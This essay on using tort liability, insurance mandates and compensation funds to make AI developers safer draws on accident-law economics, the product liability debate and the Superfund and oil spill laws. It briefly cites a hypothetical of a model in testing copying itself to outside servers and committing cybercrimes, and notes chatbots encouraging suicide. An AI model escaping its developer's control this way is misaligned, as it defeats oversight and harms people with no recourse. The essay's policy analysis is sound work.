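# Liability, insurance and compensation funds as AI safety measures that work after harm has occurred

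## How can a payment made after harm change what people do before it?

Liability law determines when someone who causes harm must pay the people who suffer it. Liability insurance and compensation funds are ways to fund these payments. Governments already rely on these tools for cars, medicines, oil tankers and nuclear power plants. Lawyers and economists now propose them for artificial intelligence, where the payer might be a developer (the organisation that builds a model) or a deployer (the one that puts it to use).

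Liability, insurance and compensation funds work ex post, after the harm, through a lawsuit or a payout. A licence or a required safety test works ex ante, before it. A lawsuit can still act as a safety measure because companies can anticipate the payment. A firm that expects to pay if an accident happens has a reason to spend money on preventing one, even if no accident ever occurs.

### What the injured person has to prove

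A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person, rather than a prosecutor, can sue for damages, meaning money. Suppose a chemical company lets an AI system run its valves, the system vents toxic gas, and people living nearby fall ill. In an ordinary tort claim, the neighbours must prove that the company owed them a duty to take care and breached it, for example by skipping tests that a careful operator would have run. They must also prove that they suffered damage, such as illness or lost wages, and that the breach caused it, meaning that the gas would not have escaped if the company had run the tests. The claim fails if any of these elements is missing, so a company whose system almost vents the gas but harms no one owes the neighbours nothing.

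A claim of this kind is a claim in negligence, which makes someone liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of the subject, describes negligence as the dominant form of liability. The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in a 1947 case that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden B is smaller than PL, the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Courts rarely make this calculation. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, thinks that they rely mostly on a rough sense of fairness, but notes that they demand more care when harm is likelier or larger and when the precaution is easier, which is roughly what the formula would require.

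Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm however careful it was, so a court does not have to decide whether it breached a duty of care. American courts apply this rule mainly to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes these as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care.

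Product liability covers injuries from defective products and falls somewhere between strict liability and negligence. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) sorts defects into three kinds. A design is defective if a safer one was available at reasonable cost. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one unit, such as a bad weld. A product is also defective if its maker failed to give a reasonable warning. Lawyers often call product liability strict, but the victim still has to show a defect, and for designs and warnings that comes close to showing that the maker was careless.

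Damages normally equal the victim's loss. Punitive damages exceed that loss to punish or deter. The case for them is economic as well as moral. If victims can trace only half of the harm a company causes, the company pays ordinary damages for only that half, and doubling them would make it pay for all the harm.

### A $30 million precaution

Suppose a firm's operations have a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that would do $10 billion of harm to other people. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the size, is $100 million a year. A precaution that costs $30 million a year would halve the chance to 0.5% and the expected harm to $50 million. Society would save more than the precaution costs, but would the firm adopt it?

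| Rule | Firm's expected yearly cost without the precaution | Firm's expected yearly cost with it | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $30 million | Leaves it out |
| Strict liability | $100 million | $80 million ($30 million for the precaution, $50 million for accidents) | Takes it |
| Negligence | $100 million | $30 million | Takes it |

Without liability, the precaution is purely a cost to the firm. Under strict liability, the firm pays for all the harm it causes, so it gains whatever the precaution saves society. Under negligence, a court applying Hand's test would find that the firm should have taken a $30 million precaution against $50 million of expected harm. If the firm skips it, it is liable for all the harm, but if it takes the precaution, it has met the standard and owes nothing when an accident happens anyway.

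This result holds generally. If x is yearly spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm, then society's total cost is x + p(x)h. The best level of care, x*, minimizes this sum. A strictly liable firm pays the whole sum, so it picks x*. Under negligence, if courts set the standard at x*, a firm that meets it pays only x* and has no reason to spend more. A firm that falls short pays x + p(x)h, which is more than x* + p(x*)h and therefore more than x*. Shavell credits the first proof to a 1973 paper by the economist John Prather Brown.

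On this measure of welfare, extra care is worthwhile only if it prevents more expected harm than it costs. If the same firm could spend a further $30 million to reduce the chance of harm from 0.5% to 0.3%, it would prevent only another $20 million of expected harm. The spending would not be worthwhile, and neither rule would push the firm to do it.

Under a negligence rule, if courts set the standard correctly and firms respond to it, no firm is ever negligent and no court ever orders a payment. The threat of having to pay is enough to make firms take care. But real courts make mistakes, and a firm that fears being wrongly judged careless may spend more than x* on precautions.

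The calculation also assumes that victims sue, that courts measure the harm accurately, that the firm roughly knows its risks, and that it could pay $10 billion, which few firms could.

### Where the two rules part

Courts need much less information under strict liability than under negligence. Under strict liability, they have to measure the harm and establish who caused it. Under negligence, they must also determine how much care the firm took and how much it should have taken, which means knowing what each precaution costs and how well it works. The negligence standard leaves out some kinds of care because no court could check them. Shavell uses the example of how often a driver glances at the rear-view mirror. An AI developer's equivalent might be how attentively its engineers read the results of a safety test. A strictly liable firm still has a reason to take this kind of care, because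 it must pay for the harm it causes.

The two rules differ more in their effect on how much of a risky activity people engage in than on how carefully they do it. Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) compares them by weighing the benefits people get from their activities against the costs. After the firm in the table takes the precaution, $50 million of expected harm a year remains, which the firm bears under strict liability and the victims bear under negligence. Suppose the operation is worth $60 million a year to the firm before it pays for the precaution or for accidents. After subtracting $30 million for the precaution and $50 million for the remaining harm, the operation leaves society $20 million a year worse off. A strictly liable firm would lose that $20 million itself, so it would close the operation. Under negligence, the firm would take the same precaution, make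 $30 million a year and keep operating, despite the net loss to society.

Liability rules also affect how much of an activity people do. In a numerical example from Shavell, each round of an activity costs the injurer 3 in care and still causes 10 in expected harm. Successive rounds bring the injurer benefits of 40, 20, 9 and 2. Society gains from a round only if its benefit exceeds 13, so two rounds are best. A strictly liable injurer pays for both the care and the harm, and so stops after two. Under negligence, an injurer who takes care doesn't pay for the harm, and so does a third round. With no liability, the injurer takes no care and does four.

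Courts could in principle close the gap by asking whether the defendant should have engaged in the activity so much. They seldom do, understandably, since they would have to decide, for example, how many miles a person ought to drive. The gap hardly matters for most everyday activities, because little risk remains once people take proper care, but it does matter for blasting, where much risk remains. Whether to release an AI model at all, and to how many users, is a question about activity in this sense, so the choice between negligence and strict liability could matter a great deal if a carefully built model still carried a serious risk. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, objects to the courts' habit of reserving strict liability for unusual activities, and the arithmetic above does not depend on the activity being rare.

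Under strict liability, victims who know they will be fully compensated have less reason to protect themselves. The usual remedy is to let the injurer pay less, or nothing, if the victim was careless. The problem does not arise when victims could not have protected themselves, as when an aircraft falls on a building.

### Who pays in, and who is paid

A firm facing a possible $10 billion bill for harm may prefer to buy liability insurance. The firm pays a regular premium, and the insurer pays what the firm owes to people it has harmed, up to a limit set in the policy. Those people may be customers or third parties, who neither made nor bought the product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to tort victims.

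Insurance weakens people's incentive to take care, because someone else bears the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose the firm in the table buys full cover for a flat $100 million a year. The $30 million precaution now saves the insurer $50 million and saves the firm nothing, so the firm drops it. But if the insurer can check whether the precaution is in place, and charges $50 million with it and $100 million without, the firm takes it, because spending $30 million cuts its premium by $50 million. (These figures leave out the insurer's own costs and profit.) The insurer can also preserve some of the incentive by leaving the first part of any loss with the firm. How well insurers do this in practice is disputed.

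An insurance mandate is a law that makes insurance a condition of carrying on an activity, such as driving. The potential injurer still pays the premiums and the victims still receive the money, but the injurer can no longer choose to go uninsured. Weil and colleagues think a mandate on AI developers or deployers would likewise guarantee at least some money for the people their systems harm.

A compensation fund keeps most cases out of court. The government, or an industry under government orders, collects a levy or tax, and victims apply to an administrator, often without having to prove that anyone was at fault. The United States Congress created such a scheme for vaccine injuries in 1986. Funds can pay victims quickly and cheaply, but they give firms a weaker incentive to prevent harm. If every firm in an industry pays the same levy whatever it does, a firm that spends $30 million on a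 precaution still pays the full levy. A levy that rose and fell with each firm's risk would restore the incentive, but someone would have to measure that risk, as an insurer does.

### Customers can leave, strangers cannot

Lawsuits make companies careful, but so does the risk that customers will stop buying a product they think is dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell give several examples. The painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales dropped by 90% after an E. coli outbreak in 1996. Audi lost 69% of its American sales after reports in the 1980s that its cars accelerated by themselves, although the fault may not have been mechanical. Customers can also put pressure on companies before a disaster. If buyers understand that a $25 guard on a chainsaw will save them $100 in injuries, they will pay for the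 guard, and the manufacturer will fit it without any threat of a lawsuit.

Market pressure doesn't protect people who were never going to buy the product. A pizza parlour loses trade if its pizzas poison people, but probably not if its delivery drivers run over pedestrians. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon's quarterly revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion. Informed buyers count a danger to themselves as part of a product's price, but they ignore a danger to strangers unless the seller has to pay for it and charges more as a result. So the case for liability is stronger when the victims are third parties.

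AI accidents can harm a developer's customers or people who have no dealings with the developer. Trout gives an example of each. In the first, a coding agent that one firm buys from another introduces a bug that causes widespread shutdowns. The buyer will complain and may take its business elsewhere. In the second, a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Its victims aren't customers, so they can't respond by switching to another developer. The catastrophes that most worry AI safety researchers, such as an engineered pandemic, would mostly harm people who aren't customers.

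### Does product liability make products safer?

Polinsky and Shavell argued that, for harm to customers, product liability probably costs more than it is worth where buyers are well informed and regulators are active. Market pressure and safety rules already protect customers, and victims often have their own insurance. Any additional benefit from liability must be weighed against legal costs, which average more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

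Some evidence on whether liability makes products safer comes from a period when American product suits multiplied. Small-aircraft makers' costs of defending and paying claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986, yet the fatal accident rate, which had been falling for years, began to fall more slowly. For cars, John Graham looked for an effect of liability on road deaths between 1950 and 1988 and found essentially none. He also examined five safety problems, including the fuel tank of the Ford Pinto, and judged that liability had not been necessary for the improvement in any of them. The combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus stayed the same even as lawsuits over it rose from about two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987.

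Liability may even have made flying more dangerous. Polinsky and Shavell mention a 2008 study in which Randy Nelson and James Drews found that strict liability raised the accident rate, because it depressed sales of new planes and people kept flying old ones. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues more broadly that courts find new products harder to judge than familiar ones, and that if they are biased against novel risks, they may discourage products that are safer than what people use now.

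The law professors Goldberg and Zipursky replied in the same journal with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). Their best argument is that Polinsky and Shavell's studies measure what happened when American law moved from negligence towards liability for defects, while the dispute was about whether injured customers should be able to sue at all. None of the studies looks at a world in which they cannot. This is a good objection, because we can infer little about the effect of removing liability from seeing no effect when it was strengthened.

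Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that aircraft and vaccines can stand for products in general. Much of what makes a plane safe also keeps it in the air, so its maker would attend to it even without the threat of lawsuits, and biology leaves vaccine makers few alternative designs. Congress created the vaccine fund partly because it feared that manufacturers could do little in response to lawsuits. Markets can also be slow to react. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. Lawsuits also add to the pressure from customers and regulators, who often react to information that litigation has uncovered. Polinsky and Shavell had allowed for this last effect, but Goldberg and Zipursky think they gave it far too little weight.

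Goldberg and Zipursky do not have strong evidence in the other direction. They cite a 1983 study in which George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives of large firms and found that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave designers no clear direction. These interviews did not measure whether accidents fell. Goldberg and Zipursky also point out that Graham thought liability had sometimes brought improvements sooner. Earlier reviewers of the same literature declined to conclude either way, and that still seems right. More product liability did little measurable good in three industries with alert customers or strict regulators, but nobody has measured the effect of having no product liability at all.

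This dispute is about harm to customers. Polinsky and Shavell do not extend their scepticism to liability for harm to strangers, and they think product liability is more useful for products that sell in small numbers, which get little attention from the press or regulators. But their case for liability to strangers rests on incentives, and they offer no accident statistics for it comparable to those on planes and cars. They also expect legal costs to be high whether the victim is a customer or a stranger.

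## Why might liability keep its value when nobody knows when a dangerous capability will arrive?

The firm in the $30 million example knew that it had a 1% chance of an accident each year. Nobody has a figure like that for the AI capabilities that most worry safety researchers, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and nobody knows when a given capability will appear. One argument for liability is that it depends less than other safety measures do on predicting that date correctly.

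Some measures work by limiting how many groups have a dangerous capability. Export controls on computer chips, secrecy about training methods and tight security around a model's files lose most of their value once many groups can build or copy a model with that capability. Governments and companies have to adopt these measures before that happens, so they need at least a rough idea of when it will.

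Other rules take effect when a model crosses a threshold that lawmakers set in advance. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That number is in effect a forecast of how much computing a dangerous model needs. If better training methods cut the requirement to a tenth, a dangerous model could be trained with 10^24 operations and escape the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but its officials would first have to notice it.

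Rules can also become outdated when a new kind of AI appears. Over the past decade, policymakers designed their rules around predictive AI, which estimates things such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), many of the features those rules rely on matter much less for generative AI, which produces text or images and has a different training process and supply chain.

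A liability rule contains no date, compute threshold or list of technologies. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that tort law applies to new technologies automatically, before legislatures pass any statute about them. Courts can also raise the standard of care without new legislation. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, so the owner had followed common practice. In an opinion by Learned Hand, the court compared the cost of a radio with the value of the cargo lost because the tug lacked one, and held that common practice was not good enough.

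A developer sees its own test results and knows what its next model can do months before outsiders find out. If it expects to pay for the harm its model causes, it has a reason to act on its own best estimate of the risk, and no regulator has to supply one. It will spend on precautions now if it thinks a dangerous capability is a year away, and wait if it thinks the capability is a decade away. If its estimate is wrong, it pays for the mistake.

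Liability's advantage over regulation is slightly smaller than it may first appear. Lawmakers can write regulations that stay relevant for longer, and *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* recommends that they target how people use AI and what effects it has. Negligence also depends on forecasts, because courts generally hold people liable only for harms they could have foreseen. A developer sued over a capability that surprised everyone would argue that no reasonable firm would have guarded against it. Strict liability leaves less room for that defence.

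### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives the standard economic account of when to use liability and when to use regulation. The choice depends on four conditions: whether firms or the government know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for all the harm, whether they would face a lawsuit at all, and what each system costs to run. Uncertainty about timing, which the paper does not list separately, falls under the first condition, because a regulator that cannot tell when a danger will arrive lacks important information. Liability could still be the wrong tool because of the other three conditions.

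Liability works better when firms understand their risks better than the government does, as AI developers do for now. Ramakrishnan notes that the leading expertise is concentrated inside the companies. Many outside evaluators used to work there, may still hold shares, and depend on the companies' goodwill for access to their models. But even developers don't yet understand well how a model might evade human control, and liability gives them a reason not to find out. If a developer's test reveals a danger, victims' lawyers can later use the result against the developer. Ramakrishnan finds this effect "quite disturbing", because society relies on these companies to discover the risks.

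A firm cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of damages stops growing once the possible harm exceeds the firm's assets. This hardly matters when a chatbot gives bad tax advice, but an engineered pandemic could cost more than any developer is worth.

Victims can sue only if they know who harmed them. Families who blame a chatbot for a relative's suicide can often point to saved conversations with a named company's product, and several have sued. But someone who loses their savings to an anonymous hacker may never learn that the hacker used AI, let alone which company's. Victims who know whom to sue still need experts to explain what the developer did wrong, and Ramakrishnan expects such experts to be hard to find because of their ties to the industry. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes letting juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a model encouraging its user to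 commit suicide.

Regulation costs money even when nothing goes wrong, because regulators still have to inspect firms. Courts get involved only after someone is hurt. This is a strong reason to rely on lawsuits for most road accidents, since there are millions of drivers, but a weaker one for frontier AI, where a regulator would have only a handful of companies to inspect.

Shavell broadly endorsed the existing practice of leaving typical accidents to liability and directly regulating activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. By the same reasoning, liability suits many everyday AI harms, because the victims can identify the company responsible and the company can pay. Catastrophic harms look more like the hazards that governments regulate in advance, even though developers know more about them than officials do.

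### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling a new technology. Early on, control is easy, but people know too little about the technology's effects to justify control or target it well. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and users depend on the technology, and control is slow and expensive.

Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, calls AI a classic case of this dilemma. Trout hopes that the demands of insurance, like those of other market-based tools, can change as people become more confident about how likely and severe a risk is. An insurer that learns a danger is greater than it thought can raise the premium at the next renewal without anyone having to amend a statute.

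Ramakrishnan made the timing argument more explicitly in a 2024 Wall Street Journal article, *Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI*. The article argued that lawmakers should build on tort law because detailed regulation might be premature while the science of AI safety was young and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 the science was still young, but dangerous capabilities were emerging, and Ramakrishnan had changed position. *Tort Law at the Frontier* mentions Anthropic's report that one of its models had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Ramakrishnan now thinks that as such capabilities grow, it will become untenable to rely mainly on lawsuits to deal with them.

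The change of mind points to a gap in the earlier argument. If liability is a stopgap until dangerous capabilities appear, someone has to notice that they are appearing and then set up a regulator in time. That requires the forecast that liability was supposed to make unnecessary. Collingridge's dilemma also applies to liability laws. A legislature that waits ten years to tighten them will face a larger industry, with more customers who depend on it and more money to spend opposing the change.

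### What "after" can mean

Liability works after harm occurs, but whether lawmakers can therefore put it off depends on what comes later.

Liability can influence a developer before harm occurs, although the lawsuit comes afterward. Negligence law already exists, so a developer deciding today whether to run a safety test faces the threat of damages, even if the harm, the suit and the payment are all years away. This threat works without anyone knowing when a dangerous capability will arrive.

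In other cases the law comes later, after the capability has spread but before some of the harm. Suppose that dangerous models become common in 2027 and a legislature makes developers and deployers strictly liable in 2030. The law cannot change how carefully developers built the 2027 models, but it can change what companies do from 2030 on, such as which models a power company connects to its equipment, how closely a hosting service watches for misuse, and what safeguards a developer puts in its next release. The benefit depends on how much of the harm is still to come and how much of it those companies can prevent.

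Lawmakers can also apply a new law to things firms did before it passed, as the United States did for old toxic waste sites. This may get victims paid, but it can influence a firm's earlier decisions only if the firm expected the law.

How sure would the firm have to be? Suppose no liability applies today, and let q be the probability, in the firm's own judgment, that a later strict liability law will cover what it does now. The $30 million precaution prevents $50 million of expected harm, so it saves the firm q × $50 million in expected damages. The firm takes the precaution only if

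q × $50 million > $30 million,

which means that q must exceed 60%. At 50%, the firm would spend $30 million to save $25 million, so it would leave the precaution out, even though society would have come out $20 million ahead.

The figure depends on the precaution's cost relative to the harm it prevents. If the precaution cost $5 million, the firm would take it whenever q exceeded 10%, and if it cost $45 million, q would have to exceed 90%. The prospect of a later law can therefore make firms take cheap precautions at a much lower q than expensive ones.

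A later law based on negligence could do better. If the firm knew that courts would treat this precaution as the standard, it would expect to pay q × $100 million without the precaution and nothing with it, so a q above 30% would be enough to justify taking it. But it is hard to guess which precautions a court will demand under a law that nobody has written yet, and a firm that guesses wrong pays for both the precaution and the damages.

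I doubt many developers would put q near 60% for a statute that no legislature has drafted, so uncertainty about when a capability will arrive is a reason to settle the liability rules early.

### Slow courts, deadlines and races

At a United States Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked the AI researcher Gary Marcus why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more, and Hawley replied that the threat of litigation is a powerful tool in itself. *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026) reprints the exchange. The threat of litigation can influence a firm even when courts are slow, but delay weakens it. If the firm discounts future money at 5% a year, avoiding $50 million of damages in ten years is worth about $31 million today, barely more than the precaution costs. At 10% it is worth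 about $19 million, and the firm skips the precaution even if the law is certain to apply. Courts can add interest to an award to make up for the delay, though not necessarily at the firm's discount rate.

Slow courts also give a developer time to take new risks between a disaster and the judgment. Ramakrishnan describes how a developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for may "gamble for resurrection". Suppose it has $4 billion and expects to owe $10 billion, which would leave its owners with nothing. It could rush out a risky new model with a 20% chance of earning $8 billion and an 80% chance of earning nothing and causing another $3 billion of harm. Society loses $800 million on average, but the owners stand to gain. If the gamble succeeds, the firm has $12 billion, pays the judgment and keeps $2 billion. If it fails, the owners still end up with nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks a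 negligence standard may soften the problem, since the firm has some chance of winning its case and new recklessness could turn the jury against it.

Limitation periods are deadlines for bringing a claim. The period often starts when the victim is injured or could have discovered the injury, which works reasonably well for harms that take years to appear. Some laws start it when the product goes on sale. If such a law set a ten-year limit, a model released in 2027 could injure someone in 2038 without exposing its developer to a claim. A developer that expected most of the harm to come after the limit would have little reason to fear liability.

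Races between developers weaken the threat further. Trout lists the race for market share, which firms may see as a matter of survival, among the forces that distort safety decisions in the AI industry. A firm that expects to fail unless it releases first has little reason to worry about damages it might owe in ten years. Competition also makes precautions more expensive. Suppose the $30 million precaution delays a release by three months, and the firm loses $200 million in profit to a rival as a result. The precaution now costs the firm $230 million and saves it $50 million. The $200 million is not a loss to society, because the rival gains it. If a regulator required every developer to take the precaution, none would fall behind the others by taking it. Liability also applies to every developer, but each can still skip the precaution to get ahead.

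### Decisions that nobody can reverse

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so liability can influence the decision to publish only if the rule already exists at that point or the developer expects it. By contrast, a carmaker that loses a lawsuit over its brakes can recall the cars and fix them, so later drivers benefit from the first victim's case.

Some harms are also too large to be an acceptable way of learning what care is needed. Courts usually work out what care an activity requires over many cases, each small compared with the activity as a whole. If the first serious accident kills millions of people, the lesson comes too late for them, and money cannot restore the survivors to their former position. A catastrophe that destroyed the courts would lead to no payment, so a developer that cared only about damages would ignore that risk. Kierans and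 colleagues conclude from nuclear power that discussion of liability must begin when risks become visible, without waiting for the harm.

### Instead of regulation, or alongside it?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes the response of David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability."

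In an essay published three days later, Marcus supports making AI companies liable for the damage they cause, but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. Aviation has both liability and regulation, and Marcus thinks it needs both. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official whom Marcus quotes, says the same of cars, drugs and financial services.

Aviation is stronger evidence against Sacks's argument than for Marcus's. Lawsuits alone did not make airliners safe. But accidents fell no faster after lawsuits against small-aircraft makers surged, so the industry offers little evidence that liability adds much to regulation. Marcus's complaint about unclear law is more persuasive. He told the Senate in 2023 that nobody knew whether AI was covered by Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. A developer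 that cannot tell whether existing law applies to it is in much the same position as the firm guessing at q.

Hawley defended liability in 2023 on the grounds that industries usually capture the agencies that are supposed to regulate them, whereas anyone who has suffered harm can go to court. (Marcus says that Hawley now supports both liability and regulation.) A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, calls liability the most suitable policy tool for many of the problems that AI raises, and stresses the limits of federal regulation. The post responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who favours a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Frazier uses timing as an argument against liability. He says that it is too early to rely on tort law because norms for AI are still forming, and that judges lack the expertise to apply it consistently. This objection has more force against negligence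 than against strict liability, since only negligence requires a court to judge the developer's care. It would be much harder for a judge today to say what a given safety test is worth than it was for a judge in 1932 to find out the price of a radio.

In the Wall Street Journal column *The Real AI Fear*, Kessler (2026) argues that liability is much better than regulation at making companies safe. German regulators had approved BMW and Mercedes cars that let drivers take their eyes off the road, but both companies paused them in 2026. Kessler believes they did so because the carmaker, rather than the driver, would probably be liable for a crash. If so, liability restrained the companies after regulators had approved the cars. But the companies themselves cited costs, so the example is weak evidence at best.

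Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) finds that combining liability with regulation generally works better than using either alone. In the model, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks information about each firm, and liability falls short because firms may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. If only one is used, either can be the better choice.

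Liability can lead a risky developer to take a precaution that would be wasteful to require of every developer. Suppose a regulator oversees ten ordinary developers and one unusually risky one, and cannot tell them apart. Each developer expects to pay for only half the harm it causes. A basic safety test costs each developer $10 million and prevents $15 million of expected harm. Running it would save a developer only $7.5 million in damages, so none would run it voluntarily, and the regulator should require it. A more thorough test costs a further $30 million and prevents another $80 million of expected harm at the risky developer, but only $20 million at each ordinary one. If the regulator required this test too, society would gain $50 million at the risky developer and lose $100 million at the other ten. If the regulator leaves it to liability, only the risky developer runs the test, because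 it would save $40 million in damages while each of the others would save only $10 million.

The result depends on the share of the harm that developers expect to pay for. If they expected to pay for a third, the risky developer would skip the thorough test and save about $27 million. If they expected to pay for all of it, every developer would run the basic test without an order from the regulator. Much of the disagreement between people like Sacks and people like Marcus is over the size of this share, which is probably much smaller for a catastrophe than for an ordinary accident.

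The combination could also address the worry that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to investigate and disclose the harm it caused, or that never hired independent auditors. Legislatures could also make officers and directors personally liable after a catastrophe if their firm had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used. Ramakrishnan doubts these penalties would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks and to let independent parties check that they do. The records from those checks would also help victims prove their cases, which would make lawsuits a more credible threat.

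## What happened when liability laws and funds were created after a disaster?

The United States Congress rewrote liability law for toxic waste in 1980, for oil spills in 1990 and for airlines in 2001, each time soon after a disaster. The first two laws made polluters pay more, and the third made airlines pay less. They are a rough test of how much a liability law passed after a disaster can achieve, and of whether a legislature will want to pass one.

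### Buried drums

Love Canal was a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old chemical dump. Residents linked the dump to high rates of disease, and The Daily Climate reports that many had to leave in 1978 and 1979. In April 1980, a New Jersey site holding tens of thousands of barrels of toxic waste blew up. That December, more than two years after the first evacuations at Love Canal, Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), better known as Superfund.

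*Superfund*, an overview from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes a tax on the chemical and petroleum industries and broad powers to respond to leaks. The agency can clean up a site and recover the cost from the site's current owner, the owner at the time of the dumping, the company that arranged the dumping, or a haulier that chose the site. Liability is strict and can also be joint and several, which means the government can collect the whole bill from any one of these parties. Congress removed explicit references to joint and several liability after industry objected, but courts applied it anyway.

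Courts also applied the law to waste dumped long before 1980. In July 1971, a supervisor at a Missouri disinfectant plant dumped about 85 drums of waste in a trench on a nearby farm, with the company vice-president's approval. The company sold its assets in 1974, paid its debts and gave the rest to its shareholders. After an anonymous tip in 1979, investigators found decaying drums and high concentrations of dioxin, a potent poison. The government sued, then added claims under Superfund once that law had passed.

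In *United States v. Northeastern Pharmaceutical & Chemical Co* (1986), a federal appeals court ruled that Superfund applied to waste dumped in 1971, although the defendants objected that their actions were neither negligent nor unlawful at the time. The Act did not explicitly apply to past conduct, but the court noted that its liability clauses used the past tense and reasoned that a law about abandoned dumps could hardly work if it ignored the people who had filled them. On fairness, the court held that Congress needed only a rational purpose, and that it was rational to make those who had created the sites and profited from them pay.

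The question came up again in 1996, when a district judge in Alabama held that Superfund covered only waste dumped after it passed. The Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision in *United States v. Olin Corp* (1997). None of the 22 federal courts that had already addressed the question had refused to apply the law to earlier dumping. But more than sixteen years after the Act passed, the appeals judges still had to work out what Congress had intended from its wording, purpose and history.

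Superfund could not change what the plant's managers did in 1971. By the earlier calculation, an expensive precaution would have paid off only if they thought a later law was more likely than not, which seems unlikely. But buried waste can leak for decades, and people can dig it up, so a law passed nine years later could still prevent some of the harm from the original dumping. It could also influence companies still producing waste, such as Olin, whose Alabama plant made mercury- and chlorine-based chemicals until 1982. Because a site's current owner is liable, land buyers also had a new reason to find out what was under it. The parallel with AI is only partial, because a developer cannot retrieve the copies of a model it has published.

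It is hard to tell whether Superfund made companies more careful with new waste. Congress had passed a separate law on hazardous waste in 1976, so either law could explain an improvement in the 1980s. In the Missouri case, it would be easy to give Superfund too much credit. The government first sued under the 1976 law, and in September 1980, three months before Superfund passed, the plant's owner agreed to remove the drums. The work was complete by November 1981. Superfund mostly affected who would repay the government.

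Congress had estimated that dealing with all the waste then endangering the public would cost $13 billion to $22 billion. Slattum's *Is the United States v. Olin Decision Full of Sound and Fury* describes a widespread view that Superfund had fallen far short of its purpose, and many critics blamed its retroactive liability. They may have been right, since a company facing the whole bill for something that was legal at the time has a strong reason to fight in court. But a fair test would compare Superfund with the alternatives, which were to pay for the old sites through taxpayers or the industry-wide tax, or to leave the waste in the ground.

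### After the Exxon Valdez

*The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax*, from the Congressional Research Service, reports that the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill released about 11 million gallons of oil. The Oil Pollution Act became law about seventeen months later. It raised the limits on what a shipowner could owe and made polluters pay for damage to natural resources. The limits do not apply to a shipowner who causes a spill through gross negligence.

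According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the Act also significantly broadened the requirement that operators prove they can pay. Without that requirement, a higher liability limit would have little effect on a company whose only valuable asset was the ship that sank.

The Act also authorized the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund to spend up to $1 billion on a single incident. Most of the money comes from a tax on each barrel of oil. As the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Spills* explains, federal responders can draw on the fund immediately, without waiting for a court to decide who should pay. People whom the polluter has not paid can claim from the fund or sue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)*. The tax per barrel is the same however careful the shipowner is, so the incentive to be careful has to come from liability.

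Besides imposing liability, Congress required new tankers to have double hulls, so that a ship could tear its outer hull without losing its cargo, and gave owners until 2015 to retire their old single-hulled ships.

The Oil Pollution Act could influence more future conduct than Superfund could. Every tanker voyage after it passed risked a spill, and owners could reduce that risk straight away by training crews better or choosing safer routes. Liability created after a disaster suits activities like this, which people repeat many times and in which no single accident does most of the harm.

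The Congressional Research Service (2010) reports that both the number of oil spills in American coastal waters and the volume spilled fell between 1973 and 2007, in some cases dramatically. It says the Exxon Valdez spill played a large role in prompting the actions that contributed to these declines, particularly the decline in volume.

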